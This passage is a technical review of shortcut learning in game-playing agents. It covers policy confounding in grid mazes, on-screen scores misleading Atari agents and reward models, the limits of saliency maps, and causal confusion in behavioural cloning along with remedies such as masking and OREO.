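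Researchers can detect this problem by testing agents on new levels, but not from training performance. Song and colleagues trained 16 networks, most of them designed for classifying photographs, on 100 CoinRun levels. All scored 9 or 10 in training, but their test scores ranged from 2.5 to 6.5. Formulas that use an image classifier's weights to predict how well it generalizes were also little help.

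Masking works when somebody has already identified the misleading cue. Bertoin and Rachelson instead randomly swap neighbouring positions in the network's deepest image features during training, to weaken accidental links between locations and rewards. They report that this generalizes better than other regularization methods on Procgen, a collection of games with computer-generated levels. An agent can also learn its own mask, as a later section describes.

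### How a fixed route makes a clock informative

The model of f and g_θ assumes that state and decoration are linked. A timer is linked to the state only while the agent keeps to one route and one pace, as in the earlier example of the ditch at second 12. In a later talk, *Generalization Mysteries in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues suggested that some agents may overfit by expecting events at particular times, and said that the field had no clear framework for overfitting beyond the observational kind.

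In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) provide a framework for cases like this one, which they call policy confounding. In statistics, a confounder influences two variables and so creates a correlation between them. Here the confounder is the policy, which influences both what the agent observes now and what it observes later. Once the policy settles on one route, observations along that route become correlated even if nothing in the game links them.

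Their definition concerns a representation Φ, which keeps some of the variables in the agent's observations (including remembered ones) and discards the rest. A policy π confounds Φ if, for some state s and action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same kind of inequality holds for the probabilities of what Φ will show next. The left-hand side is the reward for action a in those states that match Φ(s) and that the policy actually visits. The "do" on the right comes from the study of causation and means setting the variables by intervention. The right-hand side therefore covers every state that matches Φ(s), whether or not the policy ever goes there. If the two sides differ, the representation is reliable only on the agent's usual routes.

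Suau and colleagues illustrate the problem with the Sonic clock using a small worked example called "Watch the Time", on which they trained no agents. An agent crosses a grid from a fixed start to a goal worth 1 point, avoiding cells that carry a 0.1-point penalty. It observes both its location and the number of steps taken. If it moves at random, only the location predicts the next reward. If it always follows the best route, the step number predicts the reward just as well and is enough to choose every move.

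### Forgetting the signal in the Frozen T-Maze

The researchers' main experiment shows the reverse problem, where a policy stops using information it needs. In the Frozen T-Maze, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must walk to the goal of the same colour at the far end. It gets 1 point for the right goal and −1 for the wrong one, and loses 0.1 for each step. The signal then disappears, but the network receives a stack of past observations, so it can still use the colour.

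At first the agent has to use that memory. But once it takes, say, the upper path after green and the lower path after purple, its location shows what the signal was. Under this policy, arriving at the green goal always earns 1. If we intervene and place the agent at the green goal, the reward could be 1 or −1, depending on the signal, and this difference is the inequality in the definition.

To break the link, Suau and colleagues added ice in the middle of the maze that made the agent slide from one path to the other. They trained agents on the maze without ice and averaged the results over 10 runs. With PPO, performance on the icy maze rose at first, then fell as the agents settled on their preferred paths. Performance on the maze without ice stayed high.

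They also looked for the cause inside the policy. They took the observations leading up to each position, swapped the remembered signal from green to purple, and measured how much the action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the swap had a large effect near the end of the upper path, where the agent must choose a goal. By 100,000 steps, it had an effect only at the start. So the agents had learned to use the signal at the final choice and then lost that ability, while their ordinary performance remained good. This evidence is more direct than the Sonic study's because it shows how changing one variable affects the policy.

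Two other grids gave similar results. In Key2Door, the agent fetches a key and carries it along a corridor to a door. In training it always starts beside the key, so being near the door comes to imply having the key. It fails when a test starts it near the door without the key. In Diversion, the agent's usual route never enters the lower of two rows, so it learns to ignore which row it is in. It fails when an obstacle sends it into the lower row.

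Masking would not be a simple fix in these grids. Sonic can be played without the clock, but the T-Maze agent needs its location to find its way, and it also uses location in place of the signal. The Sonic test changes the levels themselves, while the grid tests mainly force the agent onto other routes that were possible in training. Suau and colleagues call handling those routes out-of-trajectory generalization. A closer Sonic equivalent would hold the agent still for a few seconds at the start of a training level and check whether it then jumped in the wrong places.

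### Remedies for policy confounding

The remedies that Suau and colleagues tested all make the training data more varied:

- **Training on older experience.** PPO learns only from games played by its current policy, whereas DQN also learns from a store of earlier ones, called a replay buffer. With a buffer of 100,000 steps, DQN played all three grids optimally in both the original and altered versions. With only the latest 10,000 steps, its performance on the altered versions fell, because recent games all followed much the same route.
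- **Continued exploration.** In the T-Maze, DQN with the small buffer still coped with the ice if it kept choosing random actions 10 per cent of the time instead of phasing them out.
- **Random disturbances.** Replacing 20 per cent of PPO's actions with random ones prevented the decline in the T-Maze and helped in Diversion, but not in Key2Door.

Sonic's occasional one-frame delay is far less noise than the third test uses, which may be why a timetable could still work in Sonic. Adding noise has a limit, though, because enough of it changes which strategy is best. For example, a player who sometimes stumbles should keep further from a cliff edge.

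Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, found that part of the answer lies in the training rule. Many algorithms that learn a policy directly can weight each action by its value Q, the total reward expected after taking it. More often they use the advantage, which subtracts the average value V of the situation as the network represents it. The usual reason for the subtraction is to make training less noisy. Suau shows that it also gives less weight to combinations of state and action that the current policy makes common:

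A = (1 − P)(Q − Q̃)

P is the probability of that combination given what the representation shows, and Q̃ is the average value of the alternatives.

Suppose the network uses only the agent's location in a version of Key2Door where the agent can see whether it has the key. Even an agent that moves at random has the key 83 per cent of the time when it is next to the door. Moving to the door is worth 1 with the key and 0 without it. Training on these values reinforces the move when the agent has the key but doesn't discourage it when the agent lacks the key. The advantages of the move are 0.305 with the key and −0.695 without it, so the rarer case has the stronger effect. For a policy that picks the best action 90 per cent of the time, the advantages are 0.006 and −0.994, so the common successes contribute almost nothing to training while the rare failures still have a strong effect.

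In all three grids, agents trained on advantages did well in the altered versions, while agents trained on raw values did poorly. PPO normally uses advantages, yet it failed in the 2023 experiments. Suau attributes this to most versions of PPO rescaling the advantages in each batch of data to a standard size, which removes the benefit. In Key2Door, turning this rescaling on did make agents fail the altered test. Larger batches helped the agents trained on raw values in Key2Door and Diversion, but made little difference in the T-Maze.

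These are tiny grids designed to produce the problem, and Suau draws no conclusions about more complex games. *Deep SPI* (2025) considers the same difficulty in agents that learn a model of their environment and then improve their policy inside that model. Because the model is learned from the routes the old policy took, it can be badly wrong about places a new policy would go, and the agent's attempted improvements may make its policy worse.

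## The displayed score in Amidar and Seaquest

The black rectangle in the Sonic experiment covered both the score and the clock, so the experiment could not show the effect of either alone. Two other studies looked at the score by itself. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) changed the displayed score while a trained agent played Amidar, a maze game. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) examined networks that predict a game's reward instead of playing it. Saliency maps highlighted the score in Amidar and in the submarine game Seaquest, but the two networks seem to have used it differently.

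### False scores in Amidar

In Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man, the player tries to cover every passage of a maze while avoiding enemies. Atrey and colleagues used A2C to train an agent on the game. The agent's saliency maps almost always marked the yellow figure that shows the player's position. Surprisingly, the displayed score was often just as salient.

The researchers saw two possible reasons. The agent might have learned that a rising score goes with reward, or it might have built something like a lookup table from scores to moves. A lookup table can work because Amidar involves no chance. An agent that always takes the same route reaches a given junction with, say, 57 points in every game, so it can use the score to time its turns.

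Atrey and colleagues make such ideas testable by stating them in a fixed form: a concept is salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. Here, the score is salient, so the agent has learned to use it as a guide for traversing the board, which results in it successfully following similar paths from game to game. This claim can be tested by showing the agent a false score, which should disrupt its play if the claim is true.

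They tested it in ToyBox, a re-implementation of Atari games that lets researchers set the variables in the game's state. The game drew the false scores in its usual digits, and the maze and the enemies still followed their normal rules. There were four false displays:

- The score went back to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- It changed to a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
- It stayed at one number, between 0 and 200, for the whole game.
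- It started at 3,000 and fell by 1 to 20 at every step.

The researchers averaged 50 samples of each display over the first 1,000 steps. Reward differed from the normal game under all four displays, typically because the agent died early. They single out the two displays in which the score jumped around, the resets and the random numbers, as degrading play.

This is observational overfitting in the strict sense, since the score digits do not affect the maze or the enemies. The evidence is more direct than in Sonic because the same trained weights were used with every display.

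The evidence that the agent used the score as a lookup table is weaker. If it chose its moves from the score alone, a frozen score would make it look up the same entry all game, which should be as harmful as a random score. Presumably the agent also used the position of the yellow figure. The unfamiliarity of the jumps may also have harmed play, because a score never drops to 0 in the middle of a normal game. But a score that counts down from 3,000 is just as unfamiliar, and the paper does not single it out. The researchers hypothesised that the agent would leave its usual path, but they measured reward instead.

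### Similar maps, different rewards

The score's saliency, averaged over a 25-by-15-pixel box, followed much the same curve with false scores as with the true one. To quantify this, Atrey and colleagues calculated how much reward and saliency differed from their values in the normal game, then correlated the two sets of differences for object, blur and gradient saliency maps.

| Displayed score | Object maps | Blur maps | Gradient maps |
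| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reset to 0 | 0.274 | −0.10 | – |
| Random | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Counting down | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

The largest of these correlations accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation. The paper's text calls all but one of the object-map correlations insignificant, but its appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for all except the fixed score, so the link is weak rather than absent. Some of it may come from how the researchers handled deaths. After an agent died, they kept its reward at the last value and set its saliency to zero. Early deaths therefore lowered both figures, which could by itself produce a positive correlation.

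No one could have told from the saliency maps alone in which games the digits misled the agent. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency leaves the agent's behaviour "underdetermined", and that saliency maps are an exploratory tool, not an explanatory one.

This result is consistent with the maps, because a policy that responds to digits should respond to false ones too. By the paper's own criteria, similar saliency under changed conditions is evidence that the agent has learned the proposed representation. The false scores also confirmed that the display influences play, which is the most basic implication of the maps. But the maps could not show how the agent used the score, or whether that use would do harm.

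Without the interventions, even the basic suggestion would have been doubtful. Most of the saliency maps Huber and colleagues tested also highlighted the score, probably because of the value estimate.

### Claims without experiments

Atrey and colleagues also surveyed how other researchers used saliency maps. Of 90 papers, 11 used the maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, making 46 claims between them. In every claim, the researchers took the agent to be focusing on the salient regions, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. They gave further experimental evidence for only 3 of the 46.

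Two of those three claims came from one paper. In its Ms. Pac-Man test, the agent passed by a pellet added next to its usual path and continued with its usual moves. In its Space Invaders test, the aliens' triangular formation was turned upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left as before, which no longer cleared the aliens. The third claim was that a Seaquest agent did not understand the need to surface for oxygen. The researchers let it play several games and found it died mostly of suffocation.

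Some of the other claims would be hard to test. For example, it is unclear what observation could refute the claim that a Seaquest agent notices a diver but has "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Zahavy and colleagues (2016) made a claim about Breakout that they could have tested but did not. Clearing the first wall of bricks brings up an identical second wall, and only the score distinguishes the two screens, so they warned that an agent that overfits to the score might struggle on the second wall. They supported this with saliency maps and suggested training an agent without the score pixels as a next step.

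The 7 per cent figure is rough, because a single paper supplied 17 of the 46 claims. The survey is also from 2019, and saliency maps have remained popular since then. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists 32 works under that heading and refers readers to Atrey and colleagues for a detailed analysis.

Part of the problem is that most saliency methods change the picture in ways the game never would. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three classes of intervention:

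- A distortion changes the pixels but not the game's state or anything a person would recognize in the scene. Most saliency methods, including blurring, do this.
- A semantics-preserving intervention changes the state but keeps the concept under study. Mirroring the Breakout screen, for example, moves a tunnel through the bricks but leaves it a tunnel.
- A "fat-hand" intervention changes the concept as well, usually by accident. Teleporting the player to a new position is an example.

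A black rectangle over the score is a distortion under this scheme. The false scores in Amidar changed the game's state but not the meaning of the maze around the player.

The researchers used the second class to test a well-known claim that Breakout agents learn to open a tunnel in the wall and aim the ball through it. Their agent's saliency maps strongly highlighted the tunnel. If the agent recognized tunnels wherever they appeared, the saliency should have moved with the tunnel when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways. It weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the pattern, so the saliency depended on the tunnel's position. The researchers measured only saliency, not where the agent sent the ball, so the test removes one piece of evidence that the agent aims but does not show that it doesn't.

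A third test examined the researchers' impression, from watching the Amidar maps, that enemies become more salient as they approach. In 1,000 frames, the object maps showed no consistent relation between saliency and distance. The blur maps showed a weak one in the expected direction, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32 for the five enemies, but it largely disappeared when the researchers deliberately moved the enemies.

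### Predicting reward in Seaquest and Breakout

Michaud and colleagues studied reward models, networks that predict the reward for a given situation. Such models are useful when nobody can write the reward as a rule. Researchers train the model on human demonstrations or judgements, then train an agent to maximize the predicted reward. If the model relies on a spurious feature, the agent may learn to pursue the wrong goal.

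The researchers chose an easy case, in which the model learned directly from the game's true rewards while an expert agent played. The reward was 1 whenever the player scored and 0 otherwise. The model saw the last four frames, with the score visible. Blur maps most consistently highlighted the ball in Breakout, which makes sense because points come from the ball hitting bricks, but in Seaquest they most consistently highlighted the displayed score.

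Seaquest and Breakout both display a score, but they update it at different times. When a player scores in Seaquest, the newest frame already shows the new number, while the older frames show the old one. The model can detect this change in pixels without recognizing any digits. Breakout updates its display one step after it gives the reward. At the moment of reward, all four frames may still show the old number, so the model has to use the ball.

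To check this, the researchers removed the score from the screen during testing, without retraining the models. The Breakout model still output 0 and 1 at the right times, but the Seaquest model's predictions became much noisier. The unfamiliar blank area could partly explain the noise, though a similar change did no harm in Breakout. The noise also suggests that the Seaquest model had learned something besides the display, because a model that only detected changes in the score would have predicted no reward.

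### Agents trained on the predicted reward

Michaud and colleagues then trained agents with PPO for 10 million steps, either on the game's true reward or on a reward model's predictions. They ran both kinds of training with the score shown and with it removed. They had trained all the reward models with the score visible. The first two columns of figures give each agent's true reward, and the last column divides the second by the first.

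| Game the agent played | Trained on true reward | Trained on predicted reward | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934 | 540 | 58% |

Removing the displayed score in Seaquest cut performance by 24 per cent for agents trained on predicted reward and by 47 per cent for agents trained on the true reward. The true reward does not depend on the display, so a worse reward signal cannot explain the second drop. Relative to the agents trained on the true reward, those trained on predictions did better without the score than with it. The table therefore gives no evidence that the reward model trained agents less well after losing its main cue, even though it was noisier.

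The reason the agents trained on true reward did worse is unclear. They may have used the score themselves, for example to estimate future reward. The table also gives no spread between runs, so chance could explain much of the difference.

A simpler experiment in the same paper shows how a faulty reward model can still train an agent well. An agent moves on a small grid towards a goal block, which appears in one of two corners, and receives a reward of 1 for covering it. Gradient maps suggested that the reward model did not use the earlier of its two frames, although the true rule uses that frame to locate the goal. The researchers guessed that the model had learned a cruder rule: output 0 if a goal is visible and 1 if none is. When they tested it on hand-made screens, the model output nearly 1 with no goal on the grid, nearly 0 with two goals and the agent on one of them, and a negative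 number with many goals.

They then put goals in both corners. The model now output a reward of about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly less than 0 everywhere else. Those values are wrong, but reaching a goal still gave the highest reward, and agents trained on them did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. The same model would fail badly if the grid contained an object that made the goals vanish, because it would reward the agent for going to that object.

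The agent's best policy depends on how the rewards of different outcomes compare. Multiplying every reward by 10 changes the model's output greatly but leaves the best policy the same. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best outcomes, however, can change the policy completely. Saliency maps treat all changes in output alike, so they don't show which changes are harmless and which are damaging.

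### A place marker and a readout

If the lookup-table hypothesis is right, the Amidar agent used the score to tell where it was on its route, so it had to distinguish one score from another. The Seaquest model used the score to detect reward, and any change in the number was enough for that.

Two further tests could separate these uses, though neither paper reports them. Adding 500 to the displayed score throughout a game would mislead an agent that uses the score as a place marker, but should leave the readout mostly intact because the digits would still change at the right moments. Delaying the display by one step would ruin the readout but hardly affect the place marker.

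The displayed score marks the agent's place only while the agent follows its usual route, much like the clock in Sonic. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), a network learned a representation of game situations based on how play moves between them. According to an attribution method, the representation was sensitive to things that change with progress, such as keys, doors and parts of the on-screen status display. This suggests that such displays are an easy way to track progress, though it does not show that any agent used them to choose its moves.

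The displayed score is a reliable signal because it changes however the player earns points. Testing the reward model on new situations in the same game would therefore not reveal that the model is using the display. The score is a spurious feature only because the researchers want the model to learn what earns points, so that it can also evaluate situations with no score on the screen.

Michaud and colleagues recommend removing the score when testing reward learning on Atari games. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), in which people compared clips of an agent's play, had already replaced the score with a black area in all seven of its Atari games. It also hid the count of enemy ships in Beam Rider and the speedometer in Enduro.

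*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) hid the score and the number of lives from its reward model. The model learned from 12 recorded games per title, ranked from worst to best. For two clips i and j, it estimated the probability that j came from the better game as

P = exp(R_j) / (exp(R_i) + exp(R_j))

where R_i and R_j are the total rewards that the model predicted for each clip. Training raised this probability for the clip that really did come from the better game. The researchers took that clip from the same point in the game as the other one, or from a later point, so it would usually have shown the higher score. With the digits visible, the model could have ranked many pairs by reading them.

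The model still learned a useful reward with the score hidden. Agents trained on this reward averaged 221 points in Breakout, where the best recorded game scored 32, and 747 in Seaquest, where the best scored 600. But hiding the score did not guarantee that the model would learn the game's objective. In Pong, it gave higher rewards to longer games that ended without a clear win or loss.

### Saliency maps as a source of hypotheses

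Saliency maps are most useful for suggesting which experiments to run. A researcher can't test every change to the screen, and making test screens by hand takes time. Michaud and colleagues therefore recommend using maps to form hypotheses and altered inputs to test them. In both cases in this section, the maps highlighted a display that nobody had deliberately added as a cue, and changing it confirmed that the network depended on it.

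*Understanding RL Vision* offers a stronger example, because the researchers used their maps to predict the effect of editing a network. They trained an agent on CoinRun and traced its value estimate back to a middle layer, where they found features that seemed to detect particular objects. One appeared to respond to buzzsaws, which the player must dodge. They then changed the network's weights to suppress that feature. Over 10,000 levels, the agent's rate of failure due to buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent, while failures from other causes hardly changed.

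The maps showed only part of the mechanism, though. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible instead, the original agent failed 32.2 per cent of levels because of them, so the edited agent must have had another way to detect the buzzsaws.

The method also worked best on agents with varied training. Agents that trained on only 100 levels completed nearly all of those but only 62 to 64 per cent of new ones, and their features were much harder to interpret. One such agent estimated value using features that focused on irrelevant background objects, and it seemed to have memorized how many steps remained in each level. So the maps were hardest to read in the agents most likely to take shortcuts, although a map full of background objects itself suggests a shortcut.

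Beylier and colleagues, who designed their study partly in response to Atrey and colleagues, also tracked the saliency of each object through training. In their version of Pong, saliency fell first on the displayed scores, then on the ball, then on the opponent's paddle and last on the agent's own paddle. Play improved around the time of the last shift. High saliency on the score early in training may therefore be temporary and not evidence of a lasting shortcut.

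They also suspected that the replay buffer, which stores past experience, was the reason DQN's saliency maps in Breakout put so much weight on the bricks. Enlarging the buffer raised the bricks' share of the saliency from about 25 to 60 per cent, and agents with smaller buffers coped better when the researchers recoloured the bricks. The result is tentative because there were only three agents per setting, but saliency and behaviour did change together. In the mazes of Suau and colleagues, a large buffer had protected agents from a shortcut, so the best buffer size seems to depend on the cue.

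Zuo, Khan and colleagues tested the maps themselves in *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2025), comparing six methods on game-playing agents and a driving simulator. One measure was how often an agent still chose its original action when shown only the parts of the screen that a map marked as important. In Seaquest, the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues scored 44.6 per cent, and SARFA, which focuses on the chosen action, scored 44.8. The paper's own method, VisionMask, scored 99.6.

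VisionMask trains a second network to produce maps that pass this kind of test, so its high score is not surprising. The blur method was designed to show which regions the output is sensitive to, and those regions may not be enough to reproduce the action. A trained mask may also steer the agent by its shape instead of revealing what the agent normally uses. Even a perfect result on this test would not show whether the agent uses the displayed score as a place marker or reads its value.

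A region that a map leaves dark may matter too. Maier and colleagues showed this on their rebuilt Atari console. In Space Invaders, the joystick moves the player's cannon, but a plain gradient from the joystick to the screen was exactly zero because the console stores the cannon's position as a whole number, and a gradient cannot pass through that step. When they replaced the step with a smooth approximation, the whole effect appeared on the cannon, as it should.

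## Imitation learning with the player's last move shown on screen

In imitation learning, a game-playing agent learns from recordings of an expert, who may be a person or a trained program, instead of from reward. In the simplest version, behavioural cloning, a network learns to predict the expert's move on each recorded screen. Training lowers the loss −log π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability the network gives to the recorded move a on screen s. The network never has to play the game during training.

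An expert's next move is usually the same as the last one. In the recordings behind *Game-TARS* (2025), a ByteDance agent that plays through keyboard and mouse, more than 90 per cent of actions repeated the one before. A network that can see the last move can therefore be right nine times in ten by copying it, but its errors come when the expert reacted to something. Once the network plays for itself, the last move on screen is its own, so a network that only copied would hold down whatever key it pressed first.

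In this setting, *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes policies that treat something correlated with the expert's action as its cause. In the paper's example, a car has a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained with the dashboard in view may learn to brake only when the light is on. Hiding the dashboard forces the network to rely on the road instead.

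### A white number in the corner

De Haan and colleagues recreated the problem in Pong and two driving games, Enduro and UpNDown. They trained an expert on each game with PPO and recorded its play. One imitator learned from the ordinary screens, and another learned from the same screens with a white number in the lower left corner indicating the expert's previous action. Both networks had the same design and saw two consecutive frames. The number showed only a past move, whereas the hint pixels of Greydanus and colleagues revealed the expert's next one.

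The imitators trained with and without the previous action on screen both made almost no errors on recordings held back from training. In Pong, the imitator shown the previous action had a lower loss but earned less reward when it played. Across the Atari games and two simpler control tasks, imitators shown the previous action either needed many more recordings to play as well as those without it or never played as well.

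The paper also cites a driving experiment in the game GTA V with the same pattern. A network that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one without them (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better), but it averaged more collisions when it drove (6.49 against 3.38).

Held-out recordings can't expose the shortcut because they come from the same expert, whose last move still predicts the next. More careful statistics on the recordings failed too. In MountainCar, a task where a weak car must rock its way up a hill, de Haan and colleagues measured how much information each input carried about the expert's action. The two real causes, the car's position and speed, carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits, and the previous action carried 0.654. They then applied a standard test for a cause, measuring how much information each input added once the preceding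 state and action were known. The results were 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027 bits, so all three inputs looked irrelevant, though the previous action looked slightly more relevant than the real causes. The test fails because the preceding state and action fully determine the car's current position and speed, which therefore add no new information.

### Choosing a mask by intervention

Their remedy is to hide parts of the input and find out by experiment which parts the policy needs. It has three steps.

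First, a network called a β-VAE compresses each screen into a short list of numbers and learns to rebuild the screen from them. Training encourages each number to represent a separate factor, such as the height of the ball. De Haan and colleagues used 30 factors for Pong and Enduro and 50 for UpNDown.

Second, they train one policy that works with any mask over those factors:

π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G])

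X is the list of factors, G is a mask of ones and zeros, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists item by item, so a zero in G hides the matching factor. The network f also receives G, so it can distinguish a hidden factor from one whose value is zero. Training draws masks at random. With 30 factors there are more than a billion possible masks, far too many to train a separate policy for each.

The last step is to choose a mask, and one way is to test masks by playing the game. The program picks a mask, plays a whole game with it and records the total reward. After each game it uses linear regression to fit a weight to every factor, then favours masks that show the factors with high weights.

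As an example with invented scores, suppose Pong had only two factors, the ball and the drawn number. The policy scores −15 with both visible, 15 with only the ball, and −21 with only the number or with neither. Showing the ball raises the average score from −21 to 0, so its weight is 21. Showing the number lowers the average from −3 to −18, so its weight is −15. The final mask keeps the ball and hides the number.

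The other way to choose a mask is to ask the expert. Policies with random masks play for a while, and the program collects the screens on which they disagree most. The expert gives the right move for each of those screens, and the program looks for the mask whose policy best matches the expert's moves.

Choosing the mask by playing the game improved on the confused imitator in all three Atari games. In Pong and UpNDown, it matched an imitator that used the same kind of compressed input but had never seen the number showing the last move. The compression itself reduced performance somewhat. To check what the chosen Pong mask hid, the researchers randomized the masked factors and rebuilt the picture. The number changed or became unreadable, while the ball and paddles stayed where they were.

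Asking the expert worked in the two simpler tasks but not on Atari. The researchers' explanation is that agreeing with the expert is an imperfect proxy for scoring well. That seems plausible for Pong, where many disagreements don't affect the score but one at the wrong moment loses the point.

Each version has requirements that a practitioner may not be able to meet. Playing the game requires a running game with a score and lets bad policies act, which is harmless on Atari but not in a car. Querying the expert requires one who is still available and can label unfamiliar screens. Both versions also need factors that separate the ball from the number, because hiding a factor that mixes them hides the ball too. When de Haan and colleagues deliberately mixed MountainCar's three inputs, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with playing and from −140 to −165 with expert queries.

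*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses control over the starting state instead of consulting the expert or using the score. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, its method never hides a feature that influences the expert. The method still needs separated factors, and the paper tests it on balancing a pole and moving a simulated arm, not on games.

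### Dropping whole objects at random

A cue that is part of the game can cause similar harm. In *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2021) cloned an expert's play in Pong with the scoreboard either visible or masked, and tested each imitator both ways. The scores range from −21 to 21 and are averages over four runs.

| Scoreboard in training | Tested with scoreboard visible | Tested with scoreboard masked |
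| --- | --- | --- |
| Visible | 3.1 | −15.6 |
| Masked | 15.9 | 16.6 |

The first column of scores is the most informative. Both imitators played on the ordinary Pong screen, and the one that had never seen the digits won by a much larger margin. Unfamiliarity can't explain this difference, since the digits were new only to the better player. Unfamiliarity may explain part of the −15.6 score, which also varied a lot between runs.

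One possible reason the score predicts the expert's move is memorization. The Pong dataset held 20 games, and a given score comes up at most once per game, so the digits narrow the screen down to 20 rallies or fewer.

Park and colleagues designed OREO to work without anyone having to name the cue. It first trains a VQ-VAE, a compression network that divides the screen into a grid and assigns each cell one of 512 codes. Cells that look alike tend to get the same code or similar ones, so the codes roughly correspond to objects. The policy then learns by behavioural cloning, but for each training image OREO switches off each code with a probability of one half, which sets all the policy's internal features at cells with that code to zero together. The masking is applied inside the network, not on the screen, and only during training.

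Ordinary dropout also zeroes features at random, but it treats each one separately. Suppose the drawn number covers four cells, with one feature per cell. Dropout at 50 per cent hides all four together one time in 16, so part of the number nearly always remains. If the four cells share a code, OREO hides them together half the time, and the policy then has to predict the move from other features.

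The researchers tested this on 27 Atari games, with and without the previous action drawn on the screen. The table shows mean scores on a scale where random play scores 0 per cent and a human player scores 100. DropBlock is a variant of dropout that hides square patches of features.

| Method | Previous action drawn | Previous action not drawn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain cloning | 73.2% | 82.0% |
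| Dropout | 79.0% | 91.5% |
| DropBlock | 91.7% | 99.0% |
| OREO | 105.6% | 114.9% |

OREO leads plain cloning by 32.4 points with the drawn action and 32.9 without it, so most of its advantage doesn't come from correcting for the drawn action. It may have weakened the influence of natural cues such as the scoreboard, or simply helped the networks generalize. In ordinary Pong, Park and colleagues report scores of 12.5 for OREO and 3.7 for plain cloning, a gain nearly as large as the one from masking the scoreboard by hand.

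A few games also have a large effect on the means. With the last action drawn on the screen, OREO's median score across games was 51.2 per cent, compared with 47.4 for dropout. Without it, the medians were nearly equal, at 53.6 for OREO and 53.3 for dropout.

Drawing the last action on screen did less harm here than de Haan and colleagues' results suggest. Plain cloning scored higher with it in 8 of the 27 games, including Enduro and UpNDown, and in Pong it made almost no difference (3.2 against 3.7). The experts were DQN agents instead of PPO agents, and the imitators saw one frame instead of two. Either difference could have affected the results.

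Park and colleagues also rebuilt de Haan's method, and it did poorly. With the last move drawn on screen and no games played to choose the mask, it averaged 71.7 per cent, slightly below plain cloning. Playing a hundred games to choose the mask helped a little, but OREO remained ahead in most of the six games they compared. The image factors seem to have been the problem, since a policy using them predicted the expert's moves no better than chance until the researchers added move prediction to the β-VAE's training.

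OREO's main practical advantage is that it needs only recordings. With just five recorded games, however, it lost its lead over dropout and DropBlock, probably because the VQ-VAE trains unreliably on so few images. Training takes about six hours instead of three. OREO also does not identify which objects matter, so it is as likely to hide the ball as the scoreboard.

### The same test with human players

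These Atari recordings all came from trained networks. For *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) instead recorded 1,160 minutes of people playing 15 games. Drawing the player's last move on screen lowered the score of plain cloning in every game, including from 8,646 to 3,597 in Qbert and from 734 to 263 in Demon Attack. Perhaps people hold the joystick in one position for longer than a trained network does, which would make their last move a better predictor of their next one.

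OREO helped less on these recordings. It improved on plain cloning by 13.0 per cent on average without the drawn action and 11.3 per cent with it, but did worse than plain cloning in 4 of the 15 games with the drawn action. In Qbert with the drawn action, it scored 4,508, about half of what plain cloning scored without the drawn action. A later section covers the researchers' own method, which uses recordings of where the players looked.

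### When nobody draws the action

Even with the number removed, an imitator that sees a stack of frames can still learn to copy the player's last move, because the frames reveal it. If the paddle rose between two frames, the last move was "up". *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that imitators commonly recover past actions from earlier frames, and that many studies found that imitators given a history of frames played worse than those given a single frame.

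Park and colleagues' results fit this. On eight games with the player's last action drawn on screen, giving plain behavioural cloning four frames instead of one lowered its mean score from 70.8 to 62.3 per cent, even though four frames show which way things are moving. OREO's score also fell, from 100.1 to 87.4 per cent.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and trains the network to discard information about the previous action. This worked well on six simulated control tasks with lists of numbers as input, but the improvement on images was not significant.

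More recent game-playing models learn from far larger collections of video, and some of these videos already show the player's actions on screen, without researchers adding them. For *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 40,000 hours of online video from more than 1,000 games, choosing videos in which the player displays a picture of the controller with the pressed buttons lit up. They used one network to read the buttons and label each frame with an action, then masked the controller so that the game-playing model could not read the buttons too. This cue is more dangerous than de Haan's number because it shows the action that the model has to predict.

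Masking a picture of the controller is an easy decision because players don't need to see it. The decision is harder if the expert relied on what the mask hides from the learner. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies this problem on 12 Atari games, with a learner that uses a modified DQN instead of pure imitation. In Gopher, a farmer defends carrots from a burrowing gopher, and the demonstrator stays close to the gopher by tracking its movements underground. With the tunnel and the score masked, the learner could not copy that strategy. It waited near the centre, moved only when the gopher was digging its way out, and outscored the demonstrator.

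Timing errors in the recordings can also leak the action. *Game-TARS* found that its recorded actions lagged slightly behind the screen, so a frame could already show the result of the action paired with it. A model trained on such pairs learns to infer what the player just did instead of deciding what to do. *Game-TARS* corrected the timing by tracking the mouse cursor from frame to frame.

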